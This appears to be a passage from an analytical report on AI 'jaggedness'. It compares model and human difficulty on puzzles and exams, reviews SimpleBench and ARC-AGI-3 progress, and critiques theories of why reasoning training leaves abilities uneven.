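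On word puzzles, model failures match human difficulty in some ways but not others. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and players list words of at least four letters that use only those letters and always include the centre letter. The data included success rates for every word, based on 10,000 players per puzzle.

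Models more often missed the words that fewer players found, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. But they also missed some words that most players found. Across all model settings, they missed "papa" 95.7% of the time, "data" 93.8% and "toon" 92.3%, compared with 11.2%, 8.9% and 8.1% for players.

These miss rates combine 39 settings. Thirty of them used small or medium-sized Qwen3 models, which found less than a quarter of all words even at their best, and 18 of the 39 had no reasoning. The 95.7% miss rate for "papa" therefore exaggerates how badly a good reasoning model does, but weak models don't account for all of it. "Papa" was a valid answer in three puzzles, so there were 117 attempts, and only five succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini made 18 of the 117 attempts with reasoning. Even if all five successes were theirs, they found "papa" only 28% of the time, while at their larger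 reasoning budgets they found more than half of all words.

Tuck and Verma suggest that models find words with repeated letters or unusual spellings less plausible, but they did not test this. A model may leave "papa" off a list because it stopped listing too early or didn't think of the word, even if it knows the word is valid.

The players also had advantages that most adults wouldn't have. They could use official hints, and regular players probably learn words that keep coming up. "Data" was an answer in 5 of the 58 puzzles, and "nana" in 4, so the players' high success on a word doesn't prove that it would be easy for everybody.

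### Why exams say little about trivial questions

These findings are compatible because a correlation describes the whole range of questions in a test, and most tests leave out trivial questions. An exam has to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, and a question that 99% of candidates answer correctly hardly does that. The Korean data lack the 2-point questions, and the students in the code experiment got most problems wrong. Even the easiest group in *Human-Aligned Bench* includes questions that one in five people missed.

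The table gives invented failure rates for people and two models on five groups of questions of equal size, to show how much this can hide.

| | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Model A | 1% | 6% | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | 6% | 10% | 22% | 30% |

An exam without the trivial questions would not show the difference between the models. Across the other four groups of questions, each model's failure rates correlate with people's at 0.98. (Correlations between group averages are usually much higher than those between single questions.) With the trivial questions included, Model A stays at 0.98 and Model B drops to 0.60. A correlation of 0.60 still suggests fairly good agreement, even though Model B fails a fifth of the trivial questions, which almost everybody gets right.

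A smaller weakness would barely lower the correlation. If Model B failed 3% of the trivial questions instead of 20%, its correlation would be 0.97, but it would still fail them three times as often as people. A company that automates thousands of trivial steps would notice the difference.

Adding more trivial questions to an exam wouldn't make the correlation much more informative, because human failure rates on such questions are all close to zero and the small differences may reflect carelessness more than difficulty. Directly comparing how often models and people fail trivial questions is more useful. Researchers did this for ActiveVision and, more loosely, for Humanity's First Exam.

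### Guessing where a model will fail

A person's sense of how hard a written question is helps predict which questions a model is more likely to get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 5% of the logic questions in the group that people found easiest, and 38% of those that only 20% to 40% of people could answer. For someone who can check only a few answers, it usually makes sense to start with the questions that seem hardest. This sense of difficulty is a much less reliable guide for questions with pictures.

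Easy questions can still produce most of the errors if people ask many more of them. Suppose 90 out of 100 questions are easy, and a model fails 2% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. On average, it will make 1.8 errors on the easy questions and 1.5 on the hard ones. A user who checks only its answers to the hard questions would miss more than half of the errors.

Users can also rely on a model more safely when a wrong answer would be obvious. In a second survey by Zhou and colleagues, people judged whether models' answers were correct. There were few levels of difficulty at which they rarely accepted wrong answers, mainly those for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are quick to check.

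Another model's failures may predict a reasoning model's failures better than human difficulty does. Liu and colleagues selected 1,617 LogiEval questions that a small Qwen model got wrong in at least two of three attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 38% of these right, compared with 81% of the whole benchmark, which implies about 96% on the remaining questions. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the shared failures, but the gap is very large.

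Shared failures also make a second model less useful for checking answers. Two models that often fail the same questions may give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

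## Has reasoning training made AI abilities less uneven?

Reasoning training has reduced errors on many easy written tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it has made AI abilities more even overall. The answer depends partly on what "uneven" means, because a model can make fewer mistakes on trivial problems while the gap between its best and worst abilities grows.

### How to measure unevenness

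Unevenness can be measured by a model's error rate on trivial problems, the gap between its best and worst abilities, or how hard it is for users to predict its failures. The error rate is the most useful measure for someone who relies on a model for simple work. The table uses invented scores for a model before and after reasoning training to show how these measures can lead to different conclusions.

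| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 50% | 95% |
| Everyday questions | 70% | 85% |
| Following a path in a picture | 5% | 10% |

Every score rises, and the error rate on everyday questions halves, from 30% to 15%. Yet the gap between the best and worst scores widens from 65 to 85 percentage points. Failures also become easier to predict for a user who knows the scores. A user who always predicts the more likely outcome for each task is right 72% of the time before the training and 90% after it, averaged over the three tasks. A user who knows only the mathematics score may be worse off, because after seeing a score of 95% they may trust the model too much to read pictures correctly.

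Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that predictability matters more to companies than accuracy. A company can have people check only certain tasks if a model fails on recognisable kinds of task, but people have to check everything if a more accurate model fails unpredictably. The studies of difficulty concordance found that how hard a question is for humans only weakly predicts whether a model will fail on it.

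### Smoother, sharper or just different?

Reasoning training could make AI abilities less uneven because working step by step is a general method. Writing down intermediate results helps a model count letters, keep track of a family's members and plan moves in a game. A model that learns this habit from mathematics problems could therefore improve at tasks that its developers never trained it on. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, comes closest to this view. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes how the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in a shorthand of its own. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it doesn't credit reasoning training in particular.

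Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) hold nearly the opposite view in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, that AI progress concentrates where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Reasoning training relies on checkable answers, which mathematics and programming supply in large numbers and most of everyday life does not. Karpathy's review of 2025 makes this argument about reasoning training specifically. On this view, the training improves a model's strongest abilities and does little for its weakest.

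Mineault and colleagues give the example of a chess app for practising checkmate in one move. GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could write the hundreds of lines of code needed for a working board, but they often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might struggle to code the board but would at least check that the app worked as intended.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, shows how training data alone can make a model's abilities uneven. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, a puzzle of sliding numbered tiles into order on a grid. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution and on one already solved, where it only had to stop. About one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so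 a million of them probably include none. The training solutions passed through nearly solved positions at the end, but almost certainly none started from one. The model learned by imitation and had no reasoning training, so the experiment only illustrates how uneven abilities can arise.

Alternatively, training may mostly move the failures elsewhere. Gans comes closest to this view, with a theory in which larger models become more reliable but stay just as uneven in relative terms, so surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Some results fit this. Most of the remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam are visual, and several of the models that Li and colleagues tested almost never missed a hidden requirement but sometimes acted on one that wasn't there.

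These two results are not equally good evidence that failures have moved. Suppose a model makes 50 visual errors and 50 text errors, and training removes 10 of the visual ones and 40 of the text ones. The visual share rises from 50% to 80%, although the model makes fewer errors of both kinds and fails at nothing new. A failure has moved only if a newer model fails at something an older one could do. The false alarms in Li and colleagues' study might qualify, but researchers would have to show that the models made fewer of them before reasoning training.

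### The same model with and without reasoning training

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. R1 did much better than V3 on Nezhurina and colleagues' easy questions about Alice, so the training clearly helped there. But R1 had no clear advantage on the smallest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where V3 already did well.

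Other pairs show losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash at counting several words in a paragraph. In Park and colleagues' study of Korean exam problems, switching two Qwen models to separately trained reasoning versions led to more losses on the easier problems than raising the reasoning setting on the same network did. The training may therefore have caused some of the losses, although the numbers are small and the reasoning versions were more accurate overall.

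Researchers also often compare a reasoning model with its thinking switched on and off. This tests the effect of writing out the steps, but not of the training, because the model keeps what it learned even when it answers immediately. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 open-ended scientific problems. A run ended when the model repeated itself too closely or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 valid ideas per problem without thinking and 31 to 35 with it. This suggests that thinking can help even where no answer key exists, which supports the view that reasoning makes AI abilities less uneven.

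Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models' results varied more from problem to problem. The models produced very few ideas on some problems and a great many on others. They interpret this as jaggedness, but the scoring would produce much of it anyway. If every new idea has a 3% chance of ending the run, whatever the problem, the average run yields about 32 ideas, but roughly one in nine ends after three or fewer and one in twenty reaches 100. The spread grows with the average even if the model is equally good at every problem.

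A better experiment would compare two copies of the same base model, one given reasoning training and the other an equal amount of some other training. Researchers would test both on trivial problems from many fields, with and without letting them write out their steps. None of the studies above did all of this.

### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

Scores on fixed tests show how models have changed, but not why. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's prompt is designed to make models reason step by step, so models without reasoning training can also write out their steps.

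| Model | Listed by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people (average) | – | 83.7% |

The error rate on SimpleBench fell from 58.3% to 13.4% in about two years. All the models in the table are reasoning models, so the improvement came after reasoning training was introduced. Developers also changed the models' size, data and other training over this period. The scores up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, the June 2026 score from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the latest score from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit.

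Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than the human average, but the human sample is too small to show that it beats people. According to Tabbit, nine participants each answered 25 questions, giving 225 answers in total. Even if all those answers were independent, the human average would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. It is fair to conclude only that the best models have caught up with a small group of native English speakers who had at least high-school mathematics.

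GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday questions, almost exactly matching the human average. OpenAI reports that it also solved 98% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that hardly anyone could solve. The model's abilities look very uneven compared with a human's because of its strength in mathematics rather than a weakness in common sense.

### ARC-AGI-3

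Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of 135 small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post on the personal blog ddxgz, gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

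The games in ARC-AGI-3 are not all trivial for humans, although ARC Prize describes the test as fully solvable by them. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game, in a study of 458 people. For the 25 public games, it lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In one game, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed. Solving a game at least once in about ten attempts by different people is much closer to pass@k than to pass@1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar standard for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, in which at least two people solved each task.

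The scores compare the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A model can therefore lose points by taking extra actions even on levels it completes, so its score isn't the share of games it completed. On OpenAI's own setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way because its reasoning was lost after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when the conversation gets long, which tripled the same model's score. With similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and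 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different setups. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. Part of that gain may come from better note-taking, which helps a model lose less information when the setup discards its reasoning. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and packed with information.

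ARC-AGI-3 scores are the best evidence that models have become better at unfamiliar tasks that people can solve. They don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning training, since the early models that scored below 1% were also reasoning models. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Longer tasks, same pattern of reliability

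Mineault and colleagues looked at how reliability changes with task length, measured by how long a task takes people. For each model, they used the task length it completes 50% of the time and the length it completes 80% of the time. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the 80% length would be about 0.32 times the 50% length (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to that ratio. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, the ratio stayed at about 0.2, while the 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The shape of the reliability curve therefore changed before the first widely known reasoning model appeared, and has barely changed since. At a ratio of 0.2, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time still grew from 48 seconds to more than three hours.

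People have a ratio of 0.04, which Mineault and colleagues attribute partly to people noticing and correcting their own mistakes. But a lower ratio isn't better for short tasks. Someone with this ratio who completes half of all 16-hour tasks reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 38 minutes or less. The human pattern describes persistence on long tasks, so it can't show whether reasoning training has reduced failures on trivial ones.

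### Jaggedness as hidden gaps in knowledge

Two formal theories try to explain why improvement can leave abilities uneven. Gans places all possible tasks along a line and assumes that a model knows the right answers at randomly scattered points. Between those points, the right answer wanders unpredictably, and the model makes the best estimate it can from the nearest known point on either side. If the known points are at a and b, the expected squared error at a task x between them is

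(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap, it is one sixth of the gap's length. With λ known points per unit of length, the average gap length is 1/λ. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into a long gap, and the gap it falls into has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore experience an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) they would expect from the average gap length.

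Doubling the number of known points halves both the error users would expect and the error they experience, so they still experience twice as much as they would expect. In Gans's comparison with a bridge, spans of 2 and 8 metres shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and a walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. The spans are still just as uneven relative to each other, but someone who can safely cross spans of up to 6 metres can now cross the whole bridge.

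Gans also assumes that users can't see where the gaps are, so they must either rely on the model everywhere or not use it. Relying on it is worthwhile only if the average error they experience is low enough for their purpose. If they could see the gaps, they would benefit even from a model that isn't good enough to rely on everywhere. A model's ability to signal uncertainty is therefore valuable even if its accuracy stays the same.

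Gans's result that growth leaves relative unevenness unchanged depends on new knowledge being spread evenly along the line. Reasoning training concentrates on subjects with checkable answers, so it could fill some regions and leave others almost empty. We can't tell from the theory whether it does. The theory's empirical support comes from earlier studies of AI in the workplace, such as Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants, but those studies didn't test Gans's assumptions about how errors arise.

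### Jaggedness as uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attribute uneven abilities to training. Each training step adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They estimate how much a step changes each ability and calculate that ability's share of the total change. If a step changes mathematics by 8 units and spatial reasoning by 2, their shares are 80% and 20%.

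Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance across abilities in how much each one improves over the whole of training. Their main theorem states that if training stays concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven. A second result assumes that the total amount of updating is fixed, so more updating for one ability leaves less for the others, unless they overlap enough to improve together. They propose adding training goals for neglected abilities.

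The idea is plausible, but the proof of the main theorem doesn't fully support it. The proof relies on a minimum gain for each ability, which doesn't guarantee that abilities gain different amounts. Suppose spatial reasoning receives twice as much updating as mathematics but responds half as strongly. Both then gain the same amount, which the theorem rules out even though its assumptions allow it.

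The definition also measures how unevenly abilities improve instead of how uneven the abilities themselves are. If a model's mathematics score stays at 90 while its spatial reasoning score rises from 10 to 90, the gains are very uneven but the final abilities are equal. Shu and Wei also assume that training never makes a model worse at anything.

The paper is mainly theoretical and so far is supported only by predictions that others could test. It predicts that uneven updating early in training will forecast uneven gains better than model size does, and that making a model larger without broadening its training goals will leave some unevenness. Developers could check both predictions during reasoning training by measuring the shares and testing the abilities at intervals.

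### Measured ability profiles

Prunty and colleagues estimated ability profiles for six models. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question relied on each of 16 mental abilities, which the researchers combined into eight. A statistical model then inferred each AI model's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. If a model often failed questions that required planning but passed similar ones that didn't, it received a lower planning score.

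The six models had very similar profiles. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. They included GPT-4o-mini, which had no reasoning training, and o4-mini, which did. If reasoning training greatly changed the shape of a profile, these two would probably differ more clearly. But OpenAI hasn't shown that they differ only in that training, so the comparison is rough.

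Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning on a logarithmic scale, well above the next best model's 2.37. Object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, remained among its weakest abilities. This fits the view that models improve in particular areas, though the reason may not be that answers in those areas can be checked.

The gap between the strongest and weakest abilities is hard to interpret, and comparing models on the same ability is safer than comparing abilities within a model. On average, the models scored 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, but Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a given level of demand is equally hard for different abilities. Raw accuracy was much closer, at 59.0% on questions requiring factual knowledge and 45.8% on those requiring object permanence. Object permanence scores were also the hardest to separate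 from those for other abilities.

The results can't show whether the models' ability profiles have a different shape from a person's, because there are no human profiles on the same scale. Prunty and colleagues suggest that these could be obtained by having people answer samples of the same questions.

### Do developers simply patch known failures?

Skeptics often attribute falling error rates to developers training their models on each embarrassing failure once it becomes famous. Mineault and colleagues acknowledged that a new release might fix their chess example before anyone read about it. Evidence from Rabe and colleagues on the strawberry question supports the skeptics' explanation, as does evidence from Nezhurina and colleagues on Alice's siblings.

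A patch still helps people who ask that exact question. But it can make other failures harder to predict, because it removes examples that warn users about a weakness while the weakness remains.

Patching individual questions can't easily explain the gains on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize calculates the official scores on unpublished games, each with its own rules. Developers can still train on the 25 public games and on imitations of them. That would be more like practising than memorising answers, but the resulting skill might not extend beyond games of this type.

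Researchers can use new questions to help distinguish a patch from a real improvement, especially if they also test an older model. Suppose the older model gets 60% right on both the published questions and a new set, so the two sets are about equally hard for it. If a newer model gets 95% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones, only 10 of the 35 points it gained carried over to the new set. Without the older model's scores, the newer model's lower score on the new set could mean that those questions were harder.

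Researchers need to test the new questions on people to confirm that they are trivial, and they shouldn't select questions based on whether current models fail them. That rules out the winning entries from the Google DeepMind competition that Rojas describes. Researchers could instead have people write questions on set topics, then keep every clear one regardless of how models do.

Such a test needs many questions if the remaining differences are small. With 200 published and 200 new questions, researchers could reliably detect a drop in accuracy from 98% to 90%. To detect a drop from 99% to 98%, they would need more than 2,000 of each. They would also need new questions for each generation of models, because running a test through a company's service reveals the questions to that company.
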